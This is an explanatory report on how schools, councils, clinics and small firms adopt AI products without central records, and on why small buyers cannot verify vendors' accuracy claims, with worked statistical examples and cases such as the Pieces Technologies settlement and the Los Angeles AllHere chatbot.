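# Governing AI adopted by thousands of small institutions with no central visibility

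## What can regulators not see when thousands of small institutions adopt AI?

Schools, local councils, medical practices and small companies now choose artificial intelligence (AI) products much as they choose other office software, each picking its own from any supplier. They use these products to draft letters and minutes, mark homework, answer residents' questions, rank job applicants and write up medical consultations. Usually no public authority approves the choice beforehand, and in most cases none learns of it afterwards. A regulator that discovers a defect in a product therefore often cannot tell which institutions use it. The institutions themselves often do not know how well the product works.

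### Who answers for what

A vendor is a company that supplies an AI product. European Union law uses the narrower term "provider" for a company that develops the product or markets it under its own name. A deployer is an institution that uses the product in its own work. Procurement is the set of rules and steps an institution follows to buy goods and services.

Roughly, the vendor is responsible for the product's design, later changes to the software and the accuracy of its sales claims, while the deployer is responsible for what it does with the output. A doctor who signs a note drafted by software remains responsible for it. An employer is responsible under discrimination law for the applicants it rejects, whichever program ranked them, and a council that refuses someone a service has to defend the refusal. A small institution is therefore responsible for the results of a product whose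 workings only the vendor can inspect.

Two types of public authority oversee both. A sector regulator writes and enforces rules for a field or a class of products, while an inspectorate examines individual institutions against a standard. In England, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices, which include some software, while the Care Quality Commission inspects general practices and Ofsted inspects schools. The device regulator monitors products and does not visit practices. Inspectors do visit institutions, often years apart, but their purpose is to assess care or teaching as a whole, not to list the software in use.

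Authority over American schools is even looser. Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues (2026), in *AI Early Adopters*, surveyed 29 state and territorial education agencies for the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), a research group, and interviewed staff at 14. Many agencies felt they had no authority to order school districts to act on AI, or no capacity to enforce an order. Yet the districts CRPE studied, all early adopters, wanted the states to vet AI tools for them.

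### A missing list and a missing test

Regulators lack two separate kinds of information. Usually only the vendor has a list of which institutions use its product. Nobody independent of the vendor has tested whether the product does what the vendor says it does.

Regulators may not know which institutions use an AI product or how well it works, and learning one does not tell them the other. A health regulator with a complete list of the clinics that use a transcription product would still not know how many of the transcripts are wrong. If it had only an excellent laboratory test of the product, it would know the error rate but not which clinics to warn. The vendor normally has a customer list already, because it sends out invoices, so the difficulty is mostly getting that list to an authority, but in many cases the test results do not exist anywhere.

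To act on a fault, a regulator would need to know:

- the product and its version, since a vendor can change the software behind an unchanged name, and a fault may affect one release only;
- the institutions that use it, with a person to contact at each;
- the decisions or records it affects, because a chatbot that tidies a newsletter and one that summarises a child protection file call for different degrees of alarm;
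- the results, meaning how often the output was wrong and what happened to people as a consequence.

With a good list, regulators could see which AI products are in use, which versions, and where. They could learn the results only by measuring them. Only the institution using a product knows which decisions it is used for, and sometimes only the staff member who opened the program knows.

Assembling even part of this picture from outside takes a lot of work. To map the use of AI in the front-line services of London's 32 boroughs, Worthy, Horvath and colleagues had to piece together strategy papers, council documents, press stories, earlier surveys and logs of freedom of information requests. They found twelve uses in adult social care, prominently note-taking, seven in housing, and a few others ranging from potholes to planning applications. Four boroughs had records under the Algorithmic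 Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the UK's template and repository for public bodies' records of algorithmic tools, which is optional for councils. The researchers regard London as an easy case, given its universities, its local press and its boroughs' years of experiment with such tools. The result was a table of service areas, which would do little to help a regulator find every borough using a particular release of a particular product.

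### How many institutions, and how much use

Even one country has many separate buyers. England has 317 councils and about 6,000 general practices. The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts and about six million businesses with employees, most of which employ fewer than 20 people.

The fullest survey of councils is *State of the Sector* (2025) by the Local Government Association, which represents them. It found that 95% of respondents were using or exploring AI. That figure combines use with exploration, and 52% of respondents placed their council at the beginning of its work with AI. Only 104 of the 317 councils answered, some of them in an earlier round whose answers the Association carried over. Of those 104, 99 reported using or exploring AI and five reported neither; the survey has no answers from the other 213. District councils had the lowest response rate, at 24%, and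 the Association warns against reading the results as a picture of all councils. It closed the survey in February 2025, and use has grown since, according to the review *AI in local government* (2026).

Estimates of AI use in American schools depend on who is surveyed. Gallup polling found that 59% of school educators used AI tools last year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Survey figures also show that nearly one in three district and school leaders do not use AI for operations (Langreo, 2026, *Nearly 1 in 3 District and School Leaders Skip AI for Operations*). Pupils have adopted AI faster. Dusseault and colleagues cite surveys by the research organisation RAND in which the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% in ten months.

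School administrators may know little about how their teachers use AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, describes a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers in early 2026. Of these teachers, 18% had received formal guidance on AI from administrators, and 34% had received no guidance, formal or informal. Teachers without guidance have had little occasion to tell anyone which AI tools they use in class.

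Businesses are counted most regularly, by the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In its latest results, 25.0% of businesses use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). A quarter of six million businesses is about 1.5 million separate users. Use is generally higher at larger firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found rates of 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, 21.1% among those with five to nine, and 40.7% among those with 250 or more. Many of the smallest firms therefore now use AI, and they are the least likely to employ anyone whose job is to keep track of software.

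The same data include clinics only as part of a wider sector. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the survey period ending October 4, 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. In the sector, 63.0% said they had not used it, and about 9% gave neither answer.

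### Why a survey gives a percentage and never a list

A survey of this type uses a sample to estimate figures for all businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* describes an annual sample of about 1.2 million businesses, sorted by sector, state, metropolitan area and payroll and divided into six panels of similar make-up. Every two weeks, one panel of about 200,000 gets the questionnaire. Because each panel resembles the business population, the share answering yes is a fair estimate of the share among all businesses, but it gives no information about the particular firms that the Bureau never asked.

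RAND's surveys of school districts work on the same principle with far smaller numbers. Banerji (2025) reports that RAND surveyed about 300 districts in 2024 and weighted their answers to represent all districts, giving more weight to types of district that were underrepresented in the sample. RAND estimated that 48% of districts had trained teachers on AI, up from 23% a year earlier. But the sample covered little more than 2% of districts, and weighting cannot reveal which of the others had trained their teachers.

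An official survey also cannot name the institutions that did answer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Information for Respondents to Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* cites section 9 of Title 13, the federal statute under which the Bureau may use responses only to produce statistics. The Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* states that the public cannot see which companies responded. The Local Government Association likewise removed council names and brand names from the survey comments it published. There is good reason for this secrecy, because both surveys are voluntary and a head of IT who expected the answers to reach an enforcement body would probably say less.

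Lifting the secrecy would still not produce the list. The Census asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions in the last two weeks, and a firm can give the same yes for a chatbot, a forecasting package or a feature inside its accounting software. A supplement breaks use down across 15 business functions, which gives some indication of the decisions affected, but knowing that a firm uses AI in "human resources" does not identify the product or its version.

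Even the percentage is less reliable than it looks, because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and around 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to any business function, and by February 2026 around 30% of firms in the same size class said yes. In October it changed the wording again, after an executive order, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the first survey with that wording, the health care share fell by three points, to 24.6%, while the rate for all businesses barely moved. It is hard to tell from one survey whether the new phrase confused some clinics or the drop was ordinary noise.

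The figure varies even more when surveys ask different respondents. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives between 17% and 20% for American businesses in roughly the same months. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so neither refutes the other. Either figure is enough for a regulator deciding whether small-firm AI deserves attention at all, but neither helps a regulator dealing with a faulty product.

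### What nobody has tested

Adoption surveys do not measure whether AI tools work, and in schools there is little research that does. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a review that identified more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality studies of cause and effect. None of the 20 examined a student-facing tool in a US K–12 school. More research would not settle the question permanently, because a tool may have changed by the time a study of it is published.

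Classroom impressions are a poor guide to whether an AI product helps students learn. In one randomised study that Barnard and colleagues describe, high school students who practised mathematics with a general-purpose chatbot did better than students without AI on the practice tasks, but worse on a later closed-book exam. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that the product worked.

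The buyers know they lack evidence. Among English councils that were buying AI from outside suppliers or already paying for it, 58% told the Local Government Association that knowing how to evaluate products was a moderate or great barrier, and 61% said the same of understanding how AI is embedded in a product. American state agencies also lack the evidence to help buyers. A staff member at one agency told CRPE, "I would love to know where the evidence is." Funding cuts now threaten some of the statewide surveys that record which AI tools teachers and students use. A small buyer could in principle run its own trial, but it would see too few cases to notice most faults.

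### An example to carry forward

An invented case will let us compare remedies on equal terms. A vendor sells an AI note-taker, software that listens to a consultation or meeting and drafts the written record. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls this ambient voice technology or ambient scribing. Nine hundred clinics have each bought the software separately. Every clinic has four doctors, who each see 25 patients a day on 220 days a year, and the software drafts a note for every consultation. That makes 4 × 25 × 220 = 22,000 notes per clinic per year, and 19.8 million across all 900. The doctor is supposed to read each draft and correct it before it enters the patient's record. The vendor has the names of all 900 clinics in its billing system, but no clinic knows who the other customers are.

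Governments and buyers have tried three remedies for the two gaps. A public register is a published list of AI systems in use, and the institutions using them normally fill it in. Procurement standards require a vendor to answer set questions or accept set contract terms before an institution buys. Reporting duties require the vendor to tell an authority about its own product, either by registering it or by filing an incident report when it has caused or nearly caused harm.

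## How does AI enter a school, council or clinic unrecorded?

Public bodies already have a purchasing procedure that would leave a good record of every AI product they buy, but much of the AI they use bypasses it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities were using AI from outside vendors, and five could not build their own.

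### The full procedure

For larger purchases the cities held a solicitation, in which vendors compete for a contract. The city usually starts one by publishing a request for proposals, a document that sets out what it needs. Johnson and colleagues describe six common steps, though not every city followed all of them:

1. Planning: an employee identifies a use for the product.
2. Solicitation: the city publishes its request and vendors send in written proposals.
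3. Review and award: a panel of employees scores the proposals and picks a winner.
4. Contract negotiation: the city and the vendor agree on the price, the period and each side's obligations.
5. Legislation: in some cities, the council votes on whether to accept the contract.
6. Deployment: staff begin to use the product.

One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten evaluators each scored every proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. A purchase like this leaves a statement of purpose, the vendors' answers, score sheets, a contract and sometimes a public vote. Procurement, legal and IT staff have usually all handled it, so several people can say later what the city bought and why. Anyone looking for the product will find it in these records, though they don't prove that it works.

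### Purchases on a staff card

A purchasing threshold is the price below which staff may buy without competitive bids or central review. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, employees could make such purchases at their own discretion with a city payment card. The threshold varied by city, and one IT director mentioned a figure in the tens of thousands of dollars, far above the price of a typical AI subscription. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, quotes a chief data officer as saying, "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards."

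When an employee pays by card, the procurement department does not request or score proposals, and the city's lawyers do not negotiate a contract. The city accepts the vendor's terms of use. The IT director said that the city could find the payment later in its financial data, but that nobody in the centre saw it beforehand. The card statement shows a name and an amount, but not what the employee uses the software for, and often not whether the software contains AI.

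A procurement director explained that purchasing thresholds sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. This works reasonably well for furniture, where a city that spends little can lose little, but badly for AI, because a cheap or free product can handle very sensitive material. In one city, an employee had started using a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and the city's IT director feared that it would expose residents' information.

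Suppose the invented note-taker costs $100 per doctor per month. A clinic with four doctors pays $4,800 a year, well below a threshold in the tens of thousands. The 900 clinics together pay $4.32 million a year for software that drafts 19.8 million notes, yet no single purchase is large enough to require a review.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal solicitations, but they base this on interviews rather than a count of purchases. One employee with years of experience in IT procurement said that the vast majority of software purchases fell below the threshold for a formal solicitation, which supports the conclusion for at least one city. The sample also leans towards large cities, with ten of the 19 interviewees working in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000. The researchers started with their own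 professional contacts, and they acknowledge that large cities' practices probably do not represent most local governments. The study is good evidence that these routes exist and of how they work, but it gives little indication of how much AI cities acquire through each.

### Piggyback contracts

A piggyback contract lets one public body buy under a contract that another has negotiated. The buyer gets the same service at the same price without inviting bids, and often without negotiating anything. One chief information officer said the city was "heavily incentivised" to buy this way from state contracts, because the state gets low prices and has already dealt with compliance. For a small council, this may be the only way to benefit from the legal work a large buyer has done.

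Buying through another body's contract also leaves more records than the other short cuts, since there is a contract and someone has compared vendors. But the records lack the second buyer's own assessment, which its procurement and IT staff would have written. If a state chose a transcription product for the minutes of public meetings and a council then used it in child protection interviews, the state's file would not mention that use. Some cities have added AI clauses to their standard contracts, including clauses from the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public bodies, but a city that adopts another body's contract unchanged usually does without them.

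### Donations and pilots

Donated software can bypass the rules completely, because many of them apply only when money changes hands. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how police in New Orleans used predictive software from Palantir to decide where to send officers. Palantir had donated the software, so the deal did not trigger the usual requirement for council debate and approval, and the council had no record of either. Key officials and council members did not know about the partnership, and the public learned of it only in 2018.

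Cities can close this gap by putting every vendor arrangement, including gifts, through central review. One of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied does this. A senior IT manager there said that even a donation comes with a contract and a description of the work.

Pilots are harder to judge, because a trial is often the best way for a buyer to learn about a product. Cities normally have to sign a contract before they can use software behind a vendor's paywall, and several interviewees regretted terms they had accepted before problems appeared. Some cities therefore used short-term contracts to try AI products before committing, including one pilot that cost $5.

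If nobody is responsible for reviewing a trial of an AI tool, staff may keep using the tool afterwards without anyone recording that it has become ordinary practice. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a careful pilot in Sumner County, Tennessee, where the school district tried an AI literacy tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, extended the trial to half of its sixth-grade classrooms and then kept the tool. Large districts can assign the review to a committee. According to Chicago Public Schools' *AI Tools*, a committee approves each school's pilot of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), checks progress in three phases and sends a final recommendation to a steering committee.

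### Free accounts opened by staff

An employee who opens a free account leaves no payment to trace, no request for approval and no reviewer's answer. The University of Chicago has tried to create a record of requests and answers with a separate evaluation form, though this depends on people filling it in. The university's page *Approved and Restricted AI Tools* directs researchers and staff to the form if they want to use a free tool with sensitive data, or in research that the procurement office would not otherwise review.

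Free accounts also make the vendor's customer list, normally the only list that exists, less useful. If a doctor signs up with a private email address, the vendor may not know where the doctor works.

The best recent figures on unapproved use come from health care. Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools to the sector, surveyed 518 American health professionals and administrators in December 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17% had used a tool their organisation had not authorised, including 15% of doctors and 19% of administrators. One in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care. The 57% in the headline appears to add these users to the four in ten who had only come across such tools, so 17% is the more useful number. It could be too high, because the company has a commercial interest in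 persuading hospitals that staff need approved products, or too low, because people tend to under-report their own rule-breaking. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) gives faster workflows as the reason staff turn to such tools.

A smaller survey by Black Book Market Research, which used a looser question, produced a much higher figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reports that 58% of front-line health system staff had used general AI tools such as ChatGPT for work in the past month, and 39% used them at least weekly. Their uses included writing patient letters and educational material. The survey included only 136 front-line staff, and some of them may have had permission to use the tools.

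Neither survey covers small firms, where the idea of unapproved use is harder to apply because a firm of four people often has no approval procedure. Whoever answers the Census Bureau's questionnaire for the firm can report only the AI use they know about. Unapproved use is also hard to identify in schools, where many teachers have received no guidance on AI and may not know whether a free account is against the rules.

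Staff can use an approved product through an unapproved account. Chicago's schools allow Microsoft Copilot, but their data agreement protects only staff who sign in through the district's Microsoft system. It does not cover an employee who creates a personal account with a work email address. A list of product names alone would not distinguish between the two kinds of account.

### AI added to software already in use

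Sometimes an institution acquires AI without anyone there deciding to. A vendor adds an AI feature in an update to software that the institution bought years earlier. The procurement department has no new purchase to review, and the IT department has no reason to reopen its old file on the software.

Interviewees in *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* described vendors adding AI features to office software that cities already used. The vendor often did not notify the city, and the staff responsible for AI found out only when a user pointed out the new feature. One privacy manager said the city had thousands of applications under existing contracts and no standard term requiring vendors to announce new AI features. Johnson and colleagues also report that some vendors refused to let cities opt out, and that staff struggled to disable features built into software they depended on. One city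 stopped paying for the video-meeting service Zoom because of concerns about its AI note-taker.

AI can enter a school through a change to software it already uses, as happened on a large scale in August 2026. On August 4, Google (2026) announced that from August 10 it would open the Gemini chatbot tab in Google Classroom, its learning platform, to students of all ages. The tab had previously been limited to students aged 18 and over. Google says more than 150 million students and teachers use Classroom. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the change applied only where a district had already given students access to the Gemini app or to Gemini Notebook, a related product. Google says it first announced the plan in June and that administrators can turn the chatbot off at any time. Even so, a high school principal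 in Plymouth, Ohio, learned of the change from a news story.

In the districts where the tab opened, an earlier decision about one product counted as permission for a new use of it. District staff would normally carry out a new review before younger children got access, and that review is missing from the record. A different default would have produced one. Microsoft supplies Copilot switched off for school pupils' accounts, and an administrator has to turn it on for pupils aged 13 or over, so someone in the district has to make a decision and can be asked about it later.

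Google's change attracted attention because of its size, but similar, smaller changes are probably routine. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a scan of what ten curriculum and software companies publish about their products, found that companies are adding AI features to established teaching programs.

Vendors could do this to a lot of the software that school districts use. Sequeira reports that the education vendor Instructure found districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools. The figure is based on tools launched through Instructure's own Canvas platform and covers all software, not only AI. Instructure's previous count, for the 2024-25 school year, was 2,982 (eSchool News, 2025), but it used different data, so the two figures do not establish a trend. Students and educators used only four of the 3,001 tools on average, which suggests that a district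 could start by checking the popular ones. Spending an hour on every tool would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, and vendors would have updated many of the tools by then.

AI can also enter as part of a service that an institution buys. One of the seven cities hired a company to grade the condition of its streets, to guide construction spending. The city later discovered that the company's own AI model had assigned the grades. Nobody had thought to ask about AI because the city was buying professional advice, not software. Federal agencies have far larger procurement staffs, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which reviewed 13 purchases at four agencies, notes that in some cases companies introduced AI that the agency had not required.

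### Who inside the institution knows

Whether anyone at the centre learns of these acquisitions depends largely on whether IT review is compulsory. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, every employee had to open a ticket with the IT department before buying new software. In another, departments such as the police and public schools had long run their own affairs and could buy technology without consulting IT. The IT director who described having little sight of purchases below the threshold was from this second city.

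Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff. Several cities applied such a review to free tools as well as paid ones. One city had built the review into its central purchasing system, and an analyst there was "pretty confident" of catching any AI that went through it. Like the other cities, it still could not see free accounts that employees opened without submitting a ticket.

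Compulsory review also does little about AI that arrives in updates. Even in the city that required a ticket for every software purchase, the privacy manager worried about AI arriving through thousands of existing contracts. An update to software already in use gives no one a reason to open a ticket.

Where review is optional or patchy, even well-placed staff can be wrong about whether their own institution has bought AI. One interviewee believed that their city "has never purchased anything AI related", but colleagues said that it had. If a regulator had sent that city a questionnaire, the answer would have depended on who filled it in.

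AI can go unrecorded even in very small institutions. The practice manager of a clinic with four doctors may know about every program the clinic has bought, but is less likely to know about a free account on a doctor's phone. What the manager does know is usually not written down where a regulator could find it, so it doesn't help anyone outside the clinic.

### Finding AI through the network

An institution that runs its own network can look for AI use without waiting for staff to report it. When someone opens a website on a school laptop, the request passes through the school's network, where a filter can check the address against a list, allow or block the request, and log it. IT staff can then see from the log, for example, that forty people in one department have been visiting a chatbot that nobody asked the school to buy.

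Chicago Public Schools began blocking unapproved outside AI products on its network in December 2025, according to Sequeira. The district also publishes a catalogue of the generative AI products it knows of, with the approval status of each. Approved vendors have signed an agreement not to store data from staff and pupils' use or train their models on it. The district updates the catalogue once a year, in July, and approval of a new product can take up to a year and a half. A teacher who wants a tool this term may be tempted to use it on a phone instead.

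Other districts block only certain tools. Denver Public Schools (2026) announced in January that it would block students' access to ChatGPT on its devices and network but keep Gemini as its approved tool.

Blocking works best against separate products with their own web addresses. It doesn't work on phones using mobile data, and it is less effective against AI inside software that the school wants to keep. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) gives the examples of the design tool Canva, PowerPoint, translation applications and Google Search, which now shows AI summaries by default. A school can't block Google's summaries by blocking the address of Google Search without also losing the search engine. When Los Angeles suspended students' use of generative AI in September 2026, it had to tell them not to interact with the summaries. Network logs have the same weakness, since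 they may show only that a pupil visited Google.

A small institution often lacks the people to do even this much. Someone has to maintain the list, read the logs and decide what to do about a tool that half the staff already rely on. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), from CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, reports that 65% of survey respondents named too few cybersecurity staff and the lack of a dedicated budget as the top barriers to their security work. The survey did not cover searching for AI, but in many districts the task would probably fall to the same people. Even among the cities that employed privacy specialists, most had two to five of them to review every technology purchase. A clinic with four doctors typically has none, and may get its internet connection and IT support from an outside company that has not been told to look for AI.

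## Why can a small buyer not check a vendor's claims?

A school that finds an AI product on its network still doesn't know whether the product works. The vendor usually knows which model the product runs on, how the company tested it, what other customers have complained about and what changed in the last update. The buyer has seen a sales page and perhaps a demonstration. Economists call this information asymmetry. Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Sequeira that there is "always an asymmetry" between what vendors know and what school districts know. Johnson and colleagues list information asymmetry among three problems that reforms of city purchasing have not fully solved.

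The imbalance also weakens a vendor's reason to test its product. Careful testing costs money, and a vendor that pays for it has to charge more or earn less. Buyers who can't tell a well-tested product from a poorly tested one have no reason to pay more for the well-tested one.

### What vendors offer as evidence

Much of the evidence that education vendors publish is about an older product. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, scanned ten companies and found that the research they cite often predates the AI feature. Even a sound study of a reading programme can't show whether a chatbot added later helps anyone, yet some companies put such results on the page that sells the AI version. Only one of the ten cited an outside evaluation of how its AI tool affected students' results.

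Nearly every company also used some version of "trusted by teachers", and EdReports could almost never tell how the company had measured trust. Several cited membership in industry alliances for responsible AI, which publish principles but don't test products. EdReports read only public material from a small selection of companies, so some vendors may have better evidence for a buyer who asks. A large district has staff who can request that evidence and understand it, while a small school is more likely to rely on the vendor's web page.

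Independent reviewers could check vendors' claims for everyone, but one of the largest, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, paused its reviews of education products' learning potential in January 2026 to assess the safety risks of AI products for children. It had rated more than 2,800 products. Newer programmes, including one at Boston University, pair AI tools with outside researchers, but EdReports says they have not yet produced a record that most districts could use to compare products.

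### How many notes would a clinic have to check?

A buyer with no outside evidence about a product can run its own tests. This is feasible for common errors, but a small institution has too few cases to test for rare and serious ones.

Suppose the vendor of the invented note-taker advertises fewer than one severe error per 100,000 notes. A clinic checks some notes and finds no severe errors. How high could the true error rate still be?

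Let p be the probability that a note contains a severe error, and assume that errors occur independently of one another. The probability that n notes contain no severe error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they keep is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

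p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a tester finds no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. After 300 notes with no errors, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

Supporting a claim of fewer than one severe error per 100,000 notes takes about 300,000 notes without a single severe error. The example clinic produces 22,000 notes a year, so it would need 13.6 years. If it checked every note for one year and found no severe errors, it could rule out only rates above about one in 7,300, nearly 14 times the advertised limit.

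Even a good product could easily fail this test. If its true rate is half the advertised limit, or one severe error per 200,000 notes, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 notes without one. If one error turns up, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 per 100,000, and the clinic would have to reach roughly 474,000 notes in total without a second error to bring the bound back down to the advertised limit.

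### What the clinics could do together

Together, the 900 clinics could finish the same test in days. Each would need to check 334 notes, little more than three days' output for one clinic, to reach a total of 300,600.

The result would depend on several assumptions. The clinics have to choose their notes at random, because doctors who pick their own might choose short, simple consultations. The reviewers have to catch every severe error; if they catch only half, the clinics need 600,000 notes. The vendor also has to leave the product unchanged during the test. That is plausible for the few days the clinics would need together, but not for the 14 years one clinic would need alone, so a clinic working alone would mix results from many versions.

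The clinics would also need a common definition of "severe", and even a good result would describe only their average. A clinic whose patients have an accent the software handles badly could have a much higher error rate than the rest. Hospital software has the same problem. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* warns that a model's performance depends heavily on its training data and may be worse for particular patients.

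The test is also expensive. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to compare a note with the recording, and the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, checking 334 notes takes about 56 hours and costs about $5,600. That is more than the $4,800 the clinic pays for the software in a year. The whole test costs about $5 million, more than the vendor receives from all 900 clinics in a year. A second AI model could screen the notes more cheaply, but the clinics would then need to know how many severe errors that model misses.

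Every customer could use the result of a check on the vendor's claims, including those that contributed nothing, so each clinic has a reason to wait for the others to pay for it. The clinics would also need someone to bring them together, since none of them knows who the other customers are.

### A real claim of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, has advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. A hallucination here is an incorrect or misleading output. The two figures are equal, so any difference between the claims depends on what the company meant by "critical" and "severe".

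The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. The office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time, and that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces to either clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years and includes no financial penalty.

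Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, and that the state could rescind the agreement on request after one year. There appears to have been no public development since.

"Likely inaccurate" is a weaker finding than a measured error rate, so the case does not establish how often the software was wrong. The settlement may not either. If Pieces chooses disclosure, a hospital will learn what the company counted as severe but will still have to trust the count. Only the audit would let the hospital check it independently.

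Pieces was in a far better position than its customers to run a proper test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. To check 300,000, it would have had to review about one in 18. If severe hallucinations occurred at the maximum rate Pieces advertised, reviewers reading all 5.4 million summaries would expect to find about 54.

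### Twenty pupils are too few

Schools face the problem of small numbers even when the outcome they care about is fairly common. Suppose a school takes a vendor's tool for flagging pupils at risk of dropping out and tries it on last year's records. The tool flags 18 of the 20 pupils who dropped out, or 90%.

The 95% interval for the tool's true detection rate is roughly 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, the tool would flag 18 or more of 20 future dropouts only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 99%, the tool would flag 18 or fewer about as rarely. Any rate between the two is reasonably consistent with the school's result, so the tool may miss anywhere from one in a hundred future dropouts to almost one in three.

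A rival tool that flagged 15 of the 20 would have an interval of about 51% to 91%. The two intervals overlap so much that the school could not reliably tell which tool was better. The school would need about 140 dropouts, or seven years of records at 20 a year, to measure a rate near 90% to within five percentage points.

Testing for bias is even harder, because the school has to divide its few cases into groups. If three of the 20 pupils were learning English and the tool flagged all three, the interval for that group would run from 29% to 100%.

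The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. A tool that flagged every pupil would catch all 20 dropouts but be useless. Once staff start acting on the flags, the test gets harder to interpret, because a pupil who stays because a teacher stepped in looks the same in the records as one the tool flagged by mistake.

### Do hospitals test?

Many hospitals don't test models locally, even though they have more patients than a clinic and often employ analysts, which should make local testing easier. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues used a 2023 national survey of hospitals. According to MedTech Dive, about 65% of the hospitals, or 1,696, used predictive models built into their electronic records for tasks such as identifying high-risk patients or scheduling appointments. Of the hospitals with such models, 61% had tested their accuracy on data from their own hospital or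 health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

Newer figures from ASTP (2025), the federal health-technology office, show that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Most of these hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy and bias and had monitored them after introduction, but fewer had done so for all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the 2024 survey asked hospitals what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated on local data. A hospital that tested one model out of ten may therefore count as having evaluated its AI. The percentages also do not show how many cases each hospital checked, so some tests may have been too small to detect anything but gross faults.

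Testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons that Nong's team suggested for skipping a thorough evaluation, including cost, too little technical capacity, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it. Published prices for a local test are hard to find. The bill for the invented clinic roughly indicates the labour involved, but a hospital would also have to pay someone to extract and analyse the records.

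If independent hospitals with thin margins often skip local tests, a clinic with four doctors is unlikely to run one.

### When the vendor itself fails

A larger sample would not have protected the Los Angeles school district from the failure of its best-known AI purchase, a chatbot called Ed. The district, which has more than 500,000 students, unveiled Ed in March 2024. It was supposed to act as a personal assistant to each student. Three months later the vendor, a Boston start-up called AllHere, had laid off most of its staff, and the district unplugged the chatbot. Only a small number of schools had tried it.

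The purchase went through the full procurement procedure. Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* reports that AllHere competed against two other bidders and that, under district rules, a panel would have scored the bids. Yet the company had little experience with AI and was known mainly for a system that sent families automated messages, for example when a child missed school. A senior district official later said that others had been fooled too, and pointed to favourable press coverage of the company. Such coverage is easy to find, but it often repeats what the vendor told reporters.

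The district paid AllHere about $3 million of the $6 million in its contracts. It says it received specific products and services for that money and suffered no financial harm. It is unclear what those products were worth without a working chatbot, but because the district paid as the vendor delivered, it did not pay the other $3 million to a company that went bankrupt. A small buyer can use the same payment terms without knowing anything about AI.

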